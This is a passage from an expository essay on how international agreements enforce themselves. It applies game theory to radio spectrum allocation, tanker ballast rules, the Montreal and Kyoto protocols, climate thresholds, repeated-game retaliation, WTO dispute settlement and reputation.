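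As the number of states grew, the band filled up, and poorer countries that had arrived late demanded a share. For a state with no frequency, respecting the plan meant not broadcasting. If not broadcasting is worth 0 and a jammed broadcast is worth 0.5, because the other station may eventually give up, that state gains by breaking the plan. Stein concludes that for these countries the allocation of frequencies had turned from a dilemma of common aversions into one of common interests. These countries called for planned allocation to replace the free-for-all. Stations still interfered with each other as before, but the agreement was no longer self-enforcing for every state, because those without a frequency had nothing to lose by breaking it.

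### When power shifts or a rival standard appears

Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argues that power decides which standard wins. In his view, conflicts over communications have mostly been about which point on the *Pareto frontier* to choose. An outcome is on the frontier if no party can do better without another doing worse, as with both bold outcomes in the table. Where no state could settle such a dispute alone, as with the radio spectrum and telecommunications, governments created common rules and later changed them as power shifted. They created no common rules for cross-border broadcasting or satellite observation of other countries, because power was lopsided and states shared no basic principles. A state that can broadcast into a neighbour's territory, and doesn't fear broadcasts in return, has little need of the neighbour's agreement.

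Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, finds Krasner's documentation of these conflicts persuasive but calls his claim that the results lay on the frontier "extremely strong". Proving it would require showing that no other arrangement would have been better for everyone, which the strife and waste in telecommunications at the time made doubtful. Sebenius seems right about this, since an agreement can be self-enforcing and still be worse for everyone than another. For example, a third standard, Z, could be added to the table, paying each state 1 if both use it and nothing if only one does. Once both use Z, neither gains by switching alone, although both would be better off if they switched together to X or Y.

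Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, argues that multilateral institutions, in which many states take part under general rules, suit coordination problems but generally not collaboration problems, which require policing cheats. She also expects multilateral institutions to survive shifts in power better than hierarchical ones built around a leading state. This is compatible with Krasner's finding that the rules reflect the distribution of power, because a rising state can press for different frequencies at the next ITU conference and still want the ITU to exist.

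A shift in power does not by itself break a standard. If B's economy doubles, B still loses by switching alone, but it loses less than before because more of the people its citizens deal with are in B. That makes its threat to switch more credible.

New technology can do more damage to these agreements, as happened with mobile telephones. GSM emerged from a mix of rival standards, and Europe and Japan hoped to build on it. *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015) describes their plan for third-generation networks to use a single technical design on one band worldwide, with upgrades at a predictable pace. The plan failed, which shocked the market leaders. Cheaper equipment had brought in firms with different interests, and modular designs let operators choose more freely among combinations of spectrum and equipment.

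Modular equipment raises a state's payoff in the table when its standard differs from its neighbour's. Suppose phones can handle both standards, so that A and B each get 2.2 instead of 0 when A uses X and B uses Y. B would then leave a common standard X, which gives it only 2, and A would leave a common standard Y for the same reason. The only equilibrium is now a split, which gives the two states 4.4 in total, compared with 5 under either common standard. Neither state has cheated, so inspectors would have found nothing. The same kind of change could affect any common technical standard, including one for AI.

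### Tanker equipment and access to ports

Barrett points out that some problems combine both games. The pollution problem may be a prisoner's dilemma, while joining the treaty resembles coordination if members make membership valuable enough. Treaty drafters can sometimes arrange this on purpose, as with the rules on oil tankers.

An empty tanker has to take on sea water as ballast, roughly a fifth of its capacity in good weather and half in rough seas. Tankers used to carry most of this water in their cargo tanks, where it mixed with leftover oil, and crews pumped the mixture overboard before loading again. According to a history of tanker design from the National Academies Press, separate ballast tanks were almost unknown until after the Second World War, apart from small tanks at the ends of the ship.

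A 1954 convention limited how much oil ships could discharge. Shipowners faced a nearly pure prisoner's dilemma, because compliance took the owner time and money, the benefit went to everyone with a coast, and a crew that broke the rule at night in mid-ocean was unlikely to be seen. MARPOL, the later convention on pollution from ships, replaced the 1954 rules between its parties on 2 October 1983, according to the treaty record in Slov-Lex (2025), Slovakia's legal database. Besides limiting discharges, MARPOL regulates how tankers are built, and it required large new ones to have separate ballast tanks.

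That made violations easier to detect, because an inspector can see a tank, while a discharge leaves little evidence by the time the ship reaches harbour. Under Article 5 of the treaty, in the text published by the Brazilian government, each party must accept another party's certificate as if it were its own, and port officials may inspect ships that are supposed to carry one. A ship with a valid certificate can therefore trade among all the members without proving its compliance again in each port. Members must also give the ships of non-members no more favourable treatment, so an owner can't escape the rules by registering the ship in a country that has stayed out.

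The owner then has to decide whether to fit the tanks. Suppose they cost 2 a year, mostly in lost cargo space, and a tanker earns 10 a year if every port admits it. If one port in ten requires the tanks, a ship without them loses about 1 a year in earnings, so the owner does not fit them. If three in ten require them, the ship loses about 3, so the owner does. The loss equals the cost of the tanks when one port in five requires them.

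Ports face a similar choice. A port that is alone in turning away tankers without the equipment loses most of its business to nearby ports. Once most tankers have the equipment, a port that turns away the rest loses very little business and keeps its waters cleaner. So as more ships install the equipment, more ports become willing to require it, which leads still more ships to install it.

There is a small piece of evidence from Hong Kong that this works on shipowners. When officials there proposed updating local law to match newer MARPOL rules, they told the Legislative Council that ships on international voyages already complied, because other countries had been applying the rules. The delay in updating local law therefore made little difference to those ships.

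The arrangement is limited because certificates are only as reliable as the governments that issue them, and because separate tanks remove only one of the reasons to pump oil into the sea. Crews may still want to rinse out their cargo tanks in mid-ocean, and that problem remains a prisoner's dilemma.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer relies on trade, as the tanker rules rely on ports. Its parties agreed to ban trade in ozone-depleting substances with states that had not joined. The effect is easiest to follow in the earlier example of ten polluting states, where cutting pollution costs a state 1 and gives every state 0.4, so a state that deserts a full treaty gains 0.6.

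Now suppose each state also earns 0.25 a year from trade with each of the other nine. Members must cut pollution, outsiders don't, and the two groups can't trade with each other.

| Other states that have joined | A state that joins gets | A state that stays out gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 2.65 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 3.15 |
| 9 | 5.25 | 3.6 |

A state does better to stay out when there are five members or fewer, and to join once there are six. When all ten are in, a state that leaves still saves 0.6 on pollution but loses trade worth 2.25 with the other nine, so it ends up 1.65 worse off. The trade rule changes the stable number of members from three to either none or all ten, which makes the decision to join a stag hunt.

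No state wants to be the first to join. A clause that delays the treaty until seven states have ratified it solves this problem, because a state that signs early is bound only if enough others follow, and in that case it prefers to be a member.

In the simple version, the threat isn't credible, because each member gives up 0.25 a year by refusing to trade with an outsider. If the outsider stays out of the treaty anyway, the members would all prefer to resume trading, just as the nine victims of a breach would all prefer to forgive it. Barrett's answer is *trade leakage*. When members cut their production of the chemicals, production tends to move to countries outside the treaty, which then sell to everyone else. This makes free-riding worse, but it can also give members their own reason to refuse to trade. If trading with an outsider causes enough leakage that each member loses 0.3 a year,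 refusing leaves each of them 0.05 better off on balance, so they will carry out the threat.

The parties seem to have used the same threat against a member. When Russia announced that it might not comply, the others suggested that they would restrict its trade. Barrett says the threat was more implicit than explicit, but that it worked.

It is harder to say how much of the protocol's success is due to these restrictions. Barrett gives them a central role, but he also thinks that every industrial country would have banned the chemicals without a treaty. Both can be true if the restrictions mattered mainly for poorer countries and for keeping production from moving. The evidence is hard to interpret because, as Barrett notes, a sanction that works never has to be used. The parties also threatened to restrict products made with the chemicals, even if the products no longer contained any, but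 they never did so. We would expect this whether the threat frightened everyone into joining or everyone wanted to join anyway.

### Why Kyoto had no such threat

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions. It resembles the Montreal Protocol in several ways, but Barrett argues that it lacks a crucial feature, a way to deter free-riders. He partly blames the negotiators, who in his view focused on targets and timetables when they should first have asked what kind of agreement they could enforce. He feared that the protocol would never enter into force, or would not last if it did. It entered into force in 2005, but the United States never ratified it and Canada later withdrew.

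Better negotiators could not simply have copied the Montreal restrictions, though. The ozone treaty covers a short list of chemicals, and a customs officer can stop a shipment of them. Producing almost anything emits greenhouse gases, so the equivalent rule would cover almost all trade. To reduce leakage, members would need some kind of tax at the border based on the emissions behind each product, which Barrett considered virtually impossible to calculate. (The European Union has since begun to charge for the carbon behind a few bulk imports, such as steel and cement, so it is possible for some goods.)

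Restricting trade in all goods would also make the threat less credible. In the ten-state example, members will shut out an outsider if they each gain 0.25 from the trade but lose 0.3 to leakage. If restricting all goods meant giving up trade worth 2, the same leakage would be far too small to justify it. Barrett also worried that the attempt might damage the world trading system.

### Self-enforcement or coercion

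The members of the Montreal Protocol, not an outside body, impose its trade restrictions, and leakage gives them an interest in doing so. The protocol is therefore self-enforcing as Telser and Barrett use the term. It is not self-enforcing in Stein's sense, because a country outside the protocol loses trade only when the members restrict it.

Stein's distinction has some practical value because treaty members can choose to spare an outsider the consequences of staying out, whereas nobody can spare a driver the consequences of driving into oncoming traffic. An important enough outsider may persuade the members to do so. Restricting trade with outsiders might also cause members legal trouble. Barrett thought it obvious that the Montreal trade restrictions conflicted with the non-discrimination rule in world trade law, although no country had complained to the World Trade Organization when he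 wrote. An outside tribunal could therefore weaken a self-enforcing treaty.

A country facing the trade restrictions may see them as plain coercion. In the ten-state example, a state that gets no benefit from cleaner air earns 2.25 from trade without a treaty. If the other nine join, it gets 0 by staying out and 2.25 − 1 = 1.25 by joining. It therefore joins, and ends up 1 worse off than without the treaty. Barrett accepts sanctions only against free-riders, meaning countries that benefit from the treaty but won't contribute. The other members could pay the reluctant state 1 to leave it no worse off. Rich parties to the Montreal Protocol did something similar when they paid for poor ones to comply.

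Such payments also have to be enforced. Barrett thinks that under the Montreal agreement, making rich countries pay was harder than making them cut their own emissions.

So the restrictions are self-enforcement among the members, and for a state that joins only to escape them, they are pressure from other states.

### Catastrophe thresholds

An agreement can be enforced by the harm that breaking it would cause. If emissions beyond a certain point would cause a catastrophe, a state that at the last moment breaks an agreement to limit them brings the catastrophe on itself as well as on everyone else. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". This works only if the catastrophe is bad enough compared with the cost of avoiding it.

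Suppose again that ten states can each cut their emissions at a cost of 1, but that the benefit is no longer gradual. Unless all ten cut, a catastrophe costs each of them 5. A state will cut if it expects the other nine to, because spending 1 avoids a loss of 5, but not if it expects any of them to fail, because its own cut would be wasted. This game is called a stag hunt, and all ten states will cut if each trusts the others to do so.

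Now suppose nobody knows how many cuts are needed, and every number from one to ten is equally likely. One more cut then lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, which is worth 0.5 to the state that makes it and costs 1, so each state does better not to cut, whatever the others do. They all end up with −5, when they could have had −1 if all had cut. The danger has not changed, but uncertainty about the threshold has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

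Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be has no such effect. If the loss is equally likely to be 2 or 8, the average is still 5, and a state that decides based on the average loss makes the same choice.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this theory in the laboratory in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. In experiments of this type, each member of a group gets money and decides how much to put towards imaginary emission cuts. If the group's contributions fall short of a threshold, every member suffers a heavy loss. Barrett and Dannenberg report that success was "virtually assured" when the group knew the threshold, even if the size of the loss was uncertain. When the threshold itself was uncertain, cooperation collapsed.

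Other experimenters have found the same pattern. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews this work, reports that groups coordinate effectively when the threshold is known, but that catastrophe is "all but guaranteed" when it is uncertain. Players still contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with none, but not enough to avoid catastrophe.

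*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, by Barrett and Dannenberg, finds that a little uncertainty does no harm. Its theory predicts that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty is below a threshold and fails when it is above, and the players' behaviour changed around that threshold much as predicted. The ten-state example also has a threshold. Suppose the number of cuts needed is equally likely to be 7, 8, 9 or 10. If nine states cut, the tenth can remove a one-in-four chance of losing 5 by cutting too. That is worth 1.25, more than the state gives up by cutting, so full cooperation is an equilibrium. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 10, the last cut is worth only 0.83, and full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. This matters to funders of climate science because research that narrows the range has no effect on behaviour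 until uncertainty falls below the threshold, when the effect may be very large.

The same people behave very differently in the same game when only the information changes, which is good evidence for the mechanism. But the results are weak evidence of how often governments would succeed, because governments have to persuade voters and close coal industries, while players only risk losing some money.

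The players could also trust what the experimenters told them about the threshold, while governments have no such source. As Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) recount, climate negotiators first agreed on a figure in the Copenhagen Accord, which recognises the view that warming should stay below 2 degrees. But negotiators can't put a tipping point at 2 degrees by agreeing on it. A finance minister who suspects that 2.1 degrees would be only slightly worse than 2 has little reason to pay to prevent the extra tenth of a degree.

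A known threshold would not bind every state either. I built the ten-state example so that each state's cut is decisive, but most countries emit too little to decide the outcome alone. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes the argument for large emitters such as China and the United States, without whose cuts the world would cross the threshold. If either of them expects enough others to act, its own cut may decide whether the disaster happens. A small country that expects the same can still do nothing and hope that the large ones cut enough to prevent it.

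## Agreements held by repeated dealings and retaliation

A state that secretly exceeds a missile limit is better off at first, unlike a driver on the wrong side of the road, who crashes, or a ship that ports turn away. Its rivals therefore have to make it worse off later. They get the chance because states usually deal with each other more than once. The two governments in the missile example play the same prisoner's dilemma every year, and a government that breaches the limit this year can lose its rival's restraint in every later year.

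### How patient a state has to be

Later losses deter a state only if it cares enough about them. The *discount factor*, δ (delta), measures how much it cares. A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ now, where δ is between 0 and 1. It is less than 1 because governments are impatient and because the relationship may end. If a government values next year's payoffs 5% less than this year's, and sees a 10% chance each year that the relationship will end, its δ is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

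Suppose T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, and both states follow Grim, so that any breach leads to mutual breach for good. A state that always keeps the deal gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A state that breaks it gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Here the threshold is 2/4, so each state must value the next round at least half as much as the present one. The threshold rises with the gain from a breach and falls with the harm done by the arms race that follows. If the race left each side with 2 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 0.67, because a less harmful race is a weaker deterrent.

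### When the response is slow

The formula assumes that the other side responds in the very next round. Suppose instead that the cheat enjoys T for *k* rounds before the other side responds. Its total is then T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ), and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The table shows what this requires for the same payoffs. The last column expresses δ as the highest yearly discount rate at which the deal still holds, assuming each round lasts a year.

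| Rounds before the response | Required δ | Highest discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 19% |
| 8 | 0.92 | 9% |

The government with a δ of 0.855 would keep a deal if its rival responded to breaches within four years, but not if the response took five.

Fearon derives the same condition in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, using continuous time instead of rounds. In his version, the discount rate and the delay before other states respond to a breach matter only through their product. Halving that delay, for example through faster inspections, therefore helps sustain an agreement as much as halving the discount rate. If states could detect a breach and respond instantly, none would gain from cheating.

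The delay includes both the time it takes to detect a breach and the time it takes to respond. Satellite photographs of a new missile field are of limited use to a state that needs five years to build its own missiles. The formula also assumes that the victim can still respond after *k* rounds, which it can't if the violator has already used the breach to win a war.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 fits this reasoning. The United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree on how many inspections the Soviets would allow on their territory. The limited treaty did not ban underground tests. Each side could easily tell if the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere, and could resume its own tests in response, so Fearon calls the treaty "straightforwardly self-enforcing".

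### Many deals could hold, including bad ones

A high enough δ makes compliance possible, but mutual cheating in every round remains an equilibrium, and the *folk theorem* shows that there are many others. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always guarantee itself at least P by breaking the deal every time.

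That leaves room for very unequal deals. Let S = 0, and suppose A may exceed the missile limit every second year while B must always respect it. A then averages 4 and B only 1.5. B still prefers this to a permanent race, which is worth 1, if it is patient enough. Its δ must be at least 0.84, compared with 0.5 for the equal deal, because B is most tempted to cheat in the years when A complies. Unequal deals are therefore harder to enforce. Fearon finds the same in his model, and adds that a state that suffers more without a deal will accept worse terms.

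### When the parties know the end

Suppose two states know that their dealings will end after ten rounds. In the tenth round, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both break the deal. In the ninth, each knows the other will cheat in the tenth whatever it does, so it has nothing to lose by cheating a round earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the deal fails at the start.

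Two states that instead expect another round with a probability of 0.9 will also deal with each other for ten rounds on average. But they never know that a round will be the last, so the threat of retaliation always has some force.

Fearon thinks the collapse of cooperation when the end date is known matters little in practice. It depends on every party knowing the date, knowing that the others know it, and so on. A small doubt about any of this can be enough to restore cooperation for much of the game. Governments seldom know when they will stop dealing with each other, although a treaty with a fixed expiry date and little prospect of renewal may come close to giving them a known end.

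### Punishing on a false alarm

So far, this section has assumed that the parties eventually learn whether someone cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies what happens when they can't be sure. In its example, firms agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls when a firm cheats, but also when customers happen to buy less.

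The firms agree on a *trigger price*. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume limiting output. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes this costly period more likely. If the firms set the trigger and the length of the punishment well, none of them cheats. Weak demand still sometimes sets off the punishment.

The firms carry out the punishment even though they know that nobody has cheated. If they routinely excused low prices, cheating would become profitable. Once the others have returned to ordinary competition, a firm that held back alone would lose money.

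The same can happen to two states with imperfect sensors. Suppose the payoffs are those used above, δ is 0.9, and the sensors raise a false alarm in 10% of the years in which both comply and an alarm in 60% of the years in which one cheats. If each alarm leads to four years of mutual breach, complying is slightly better than cheating. Three years would be slightly too short to deter cheating. The two states then spend an average of 4 years out of every 14 punishing each other for breaches that never happened. If better sensors reduced false alarms to 2% of years and detected cheating 90% of the time, two years of punishment would be enough, and the states would spend about 2 years out of every 52 punishing each other.

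Green and Porter argue that recurrent price wars may be part of what holds a cartel together. By the same logic, an arms agreement in which restraint collapses and recovers every few years might be working about as well as its sensors allow, even if outsiders might conclude that it keeps failing.

### Tournaments and laboratory games

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied the problem by holding two tournaments between computer programs around 1980, and tit-for-tat won both. In the first, programs sent in by 14 game theorists played a repeated prisoner's dilemma of fixed length against one another. The second drew 62 entries, and each match had a 0.99654 probability of continuing after each round, so that half of all matches would last at least 200 rounds.

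The result became famous as a hopeful one because the program never cheated its partner first. But a program's score depends on which other programs enter, and people don't necessarily use a strategy that does well in a tournament.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; journal version 2018) surveys experiments on how people play such games. It pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. After each round, a random draw decides whether the pair plays another, and the probability of continuing serves as δ.

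The first experiments of this type had been disappointing. In one from 1978, increasing the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 raised cooperation only from 19% to 36%. Each participant played a single game against a programmed opponent. In the later experiments, people played many games with changing partners, and experience made a large difference. For the 1978 payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that the same increase would raise cooperation from 49% to 62% in a person's first game, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

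The next table compares how often people cooperated in the first round of a game when, in theory, mutual compliance could hold and when it could not.

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ too low for compliance to be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| δ high enough | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| δ high enough even if the partner is as likely to cheat throughout as to follow Grim | 54% | 56% | 63% |

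People learn to stop trying to cooperate when the theory rules cooperation out. But only about half of them cooperate when the theory allows it, and that share hardly changes with experience. The formula therefore seems more useful for identifying what an agreement needs than for predicting what it will achieve.

The last row is a more demanding test, because it takes account of S, the payoff from keeping the deal while the other side breaks it. S doesn't appear in the formula, since a state that is sure its partner will comply can ignore it. A state with doubts can't. If it gives even odds to a partner that follows Grim and one that always cheats, it needs

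δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

The threshold in the running example rises from 0.5 to 0.6 with S = 0, and to 0.8 with S = −5. In one experiment, the loss from complying while the partner breached was eight times the gain from mutual compliance over mutual breach. Cooperation was very low, although δ was 0.75 and the simple formula required only 0.5. This suggests that limiting the damage from a partner's first breach of a treaty can matter as much as punishing it.

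Most people who cooperated did retaliate against cheating. Always cheating, Grim and tit-for-tat together made up the majority of strategies in 15 of the 17 treatments for which the survey reports strategies. Cooperation also didn't depend much on kindness. People who were more generous in other games did not cooperate more when the repeated game could support cooperation, and most participants in one experiment said their main motive was to earn the most points in the long run. This is encouraging for rivals, who can't count on each other's goodwill.

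Cooperation also depends on whether players know when the game will end. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games of fixed length with games that ended at random after the same number of rounds on average. People cooperated significantly more when the end was random. In games with a fixed end, cooperation often survives until the last rounds and then typically collapses, so the theoretical prediction that it unravels completely is too pessimistic.

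Imperfect information did less harm than one might expect in an experiment where each choice had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed. People cooperated about as much as Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect without errors, or more. But in another experiment, which resembled Green and Porter's model of a cartel, cooperation and earnings fell as the signal became noisier.

One experiment also bears on Barrett's concern that victims would rather forgive a breach than punish it. Embrey and colleagues added a medium level of effort to a game with high and low effort. If players expected to call off harsh punishments, they could sustain at most medium effort, but they rarely chose it. Players did use short, forgiving punishments more often where the theory favoured them. Pairs may therefore be better at sustaining threats than Barrett assumes, although he was mainly worried about large groups.

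The pooled data have some weaknesses. Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote the papers that supplied 73% of the participants, though they report that the main results hold without their own data. Fewer than half of the participants played fifteen or more games. A government may also get only one or two chances to learn how a serious arms agreement works, and so be more like players in their first game, for whom δ made little difference.

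### A longer future makes bargaining harder

All of this happens after the parties have reached a deal. Fearon argues that a long future also encourages states to hold out for better terms. His argument rests on a model in which two states first bargain over the terms and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under those terms.

In the bargaining stage there are two possible deals, one better for each state, and each state waits for the other to give in. Suppose each state gets −5 a year without a deal, 0 a year from the deal it likes less and 1 a year from the deal it prefers. At a discount rate of 10%, getting the preferred deal instead of the other is worth 1/0.1 = 10 in total, while each year of waiting loses a state 5. A state is therefore willing to keep waiting only if the other gives in at a rate of about 5/10, or 0.5 a year. The same rate applies to both states, so their combined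 rate is 1 a year and the standoff lasts one year on average.

If the discount rate falls to 2%, any deal becomes much easier to enforce. But the better deal is then worth 50 more than the worse one, while each side still loses 5 for each year it waits. So each side gives in at a rate of only 0.1 a year, and the average standoff lasts five years.

These figures describe the slowest equilibrium of the model, and in its other equilibria the states agree sooner. The result also depends on the states having only two deals to choose from. In some models where the parties can compromise between the two and know each other's interests, they agree at once. Fearon replies that each side usually doesn't know how badly the other needs a deal, and that a side can hold out to show that it doesn't need one much.

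His evidence includes trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that limited tariffs. In the round that ended in 1967, governments made the main concessions only when the American negotiators' authority had nearly expired. Two rounds later, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies. Governments would probably not have bargained this hard if they had expected to ignore the result.

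Fearon reads the early Cold War the same way. In a 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. On this reading, Dulles wanted to end the race but expected better terms later. Others have concluded that American officials preferred the race, which would make it a deadlock. One memo is not enough to settle the question, and Fearon offers his cases as illustrations, not as a systematic test.

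His model does give another reason why a good record of compliance can mislead. If governments expect a deal to be unenforceable, they don't bargain seriously, so no treaty is signed that could later fail. The negotiations left for scholars to study are mostly ones where enforcement already looked possible, and in those, haggling over terms will look like the main obstacle.

### Tariffs as retaliation

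Trade comes closer to the repeated game than almost any other field. A government can use a tariff to protect an industry at its partners' expense, but the partners can usually see the tariff at once and raise their own within weeks. The states also expect to keep trading for decades.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the GATT in 1995, adds rulings on disputes to this arrangement. A state that thinks another has broken the rules can bring a complaint before a panel. If the loser doesn't comply with the ruling, the winner may ask for permission to raise its own tariffs on the loser's goods, up to roughly the value of the harm. The agreement is still self-enforcing in the sense used here, because the WTO collects no fines and the injured state imposes the punishment at its own expense.

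The judge helps with the problem Green and Porter describe. States often disagree about whether a subsidy or a safety rule breaks the agreement, and without a ruling, one side's retaliation looks to the other like a new breach. Two states that both play tit-for-tat could then punish each other indefinitely. A ruling gives both states the same finding on whether there was a breach, and it limits the response.

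A case also takes time, and the winner gets no compensation for harm done during it, so the length of the case is part of the delay *k*. Under the GATT, the loser could prolong the delay indefinitely by refusing to let the members adopt the ruling. The WTO's founders removed this veto but let the loser appeal to a standing Appellate Body.

That body has stopped working because the United States blocks appointments to it. Since 11 December 2019 the WTO has not guaranteed a binding ruling with a right of appeal, according to the European Union's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026). McLoone's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (2026) reports that the United States blocked the selection of new members for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026. The United States says in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*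 (2026) that other WTO members have not addressed its fundamental concerns about how the WTO settles disputes.

A state that loses a WTO case can appeal to the Appellate Body, which now has no members, so the ruling never reaches the stage where the loser has to comply. Diplomats call this an appeal into the void. The WTO's legal director counted 25 such appeals, four of them over the past year (Mail & Guardian, *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO*, 2026). The United States made one in February 2026, after losing a case about tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. On the same day, it blocked a proposal from 130 countries to revive the Appellate Body (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026).

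The effect on compliance is less clear than the effect on the law. Lester writes in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that enforcing WTO obligations through complaints has become extremely difficult. But many losing states choose not to appeal, so that the ruling can take effect. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports the WTO director-general's figures for a two-year period. Members brought 22 new disputes and adopted panel reports in five disputes without an appeal, and the parties resolved eight others themselves. Sixty-one members have also joined a temporary arrangement in which they promise one another to accept arbitration instead of appealing into the void. It has decided only two appeals so far, and the United States is not a member.

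States that accept a ruling they could escape are presumably thinking of future dealings, as the theory suggests. But they may also have the least at stake in the case. The losing states with the most to protect are the most likely to appeal, so the settled cases probably make the system look more effective than it is.

Nothing physically stops a state from retaliating without permission. When the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in April 2025, China answered each increase within days, until the American rate had reached 145% and the Chinese rate 125%. In May each side cut its rate by 115 percentage points. Retaliation therefore led the United States to reverse most of the increase within weeks, without a ruling from any judge. But it did not return tariffs to their earlier level, and it had first made matters much worse for both countries.

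Smaller economies have less to retaliate with. In 2000 the WTO allowed Ecuador to withdraw trade concessions worth about $200 million a year from the European Community in a dispute over bananas. Ecuador never did so, probably because making European goods more expensive would have hurt its own buyers more than it hurt Europe. At a meeting on 24 November 2026, Brazil asked for a WTO panel to rule on additional American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Brazil would then have to decide whether to retaliate on its own, since WTO rules let only a state that brought the complaint retaliate, not others that might want to punish the breach on its behalf.

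## Agreements held by reputation

WTO members that are not allowed to retaliate against a breach can still draw conclusions about the state responsible. After seeing a state break a tariff deal, a government may ask for more safeguards before signing one with that state, or may refuse to sign. A state's *reputation* here means how reliably others expect it to keep its commitments.

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, distinguish reputational enforcement from retaliation. The victim of a breach retaliates soon afterwards, whereas reputational harm builds more slowly as more states, including some that the breach didn't hurt, come to consider the violator less reliable and deal with it more cautiously.

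Third parties sometimes also punish a violator, which is different from distrusting it. Suppose a state breaks a human rights treaty and its trading partners cut back their dealings with it. Partners that no longer trust the state will cut back where its next breach would hurt them most, while partners that want to force it to change will cut back where doing so hurts the state most. Downs and Jones classify the sanctions on Iraq for obstructing weapons inspections as punishment. They classify American threats to keep China out of the WTO because of its human rights record the same way, since the United States did not threaten China's place in environmental or arms agreements at the same time.

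Reputation has one advantage over the punishments discussed earlier, which the victims would often rather call off. A bank that refuses to lend to a defaulter is protecting its own money, so refusing takes no resolve. The disadvantage is that third parties have to hear about a breach and decide whose account to believe, while a victim usually notices a breach because it suffers from it.

### How much a good name can deter

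Let *d* be the chance that other states see a breach and attribute it to the right state, and let *L* be the value of the future deals that the violator would then lose. Complying pays when

gain from the breach ≤ *d* × *L*.

With *d* = 0.5 and *L* = 10, a violator loses 5 on average. That deters a breach that gains 2 but not one that gains 50. Better inspections would not deter the larger breach, because even certain detection would raise the expected loss only to 10. With *d* still at 0.5, the state would need to have future deals worth 100 at stake to be deterred from it.

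Attribution matters as much as detection. If everyone notices a cyberattack but nobody can trace it, no state's reputation suffers.

It is less obvious which losses *L* should include. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* reports that scholars usually count only the treaties a violator can no longer get, which may make international law look powerless in matters of security. The article proposes also counting what other states do if they take a violation as a sign that the violator threatens their security. They might arm or form alliances against it, which would make *L* much larger. This seems plausible when a state invades a neighbour, but exceeding a fishing quota is very unlikely to make other states feel threatened.

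### Guzman's theory

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman gave reputation a central place in *How International Law Works* (2008). He assumes that states are selfish and have no particular affection for international law, and asks why they would comply with it. In a review, Thompson summarises Guzman's answer as reciprocity (the fear that others will stop cooperating in return), retaliation (the fear that others will punish violations) and reputation (the need to look trustworthy in order to find partners later). *Symposium on Andrew Guzman's How International Law Works* calls his discussion of reputation the most novel and controversial part of the book.

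In this theory, a state that signs a treaty stakes its reputation on keeping it. Other states accept the promise because they know what the state would lose by breaking it. A state with a bad reputation has little to lose, so others have less reason to accept its promises, and it misses out on deals that would have benefited both sides.

Guzman concedes that reciprocity and retaliation work poorly in treaties with many members. Those treaties therefore have to rely mostly on reputation, and Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) doubts that they always can. It argues that none of Guzman's three mechanisms really applies to the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. If a member of that court refuses to hand over a suspect, a government negotiating a tariff deal with that member learns rather little about whether it will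 keep its tariffs low.

### One reputation or several

Downs and Jones develop this doubt into a theory. They start by noting that if every breach damaged a state's standing everywhere, it would be hard to explain why states break agreements as often as they do, and why the same state often keeps some kinds of agreement much more reliably than others.

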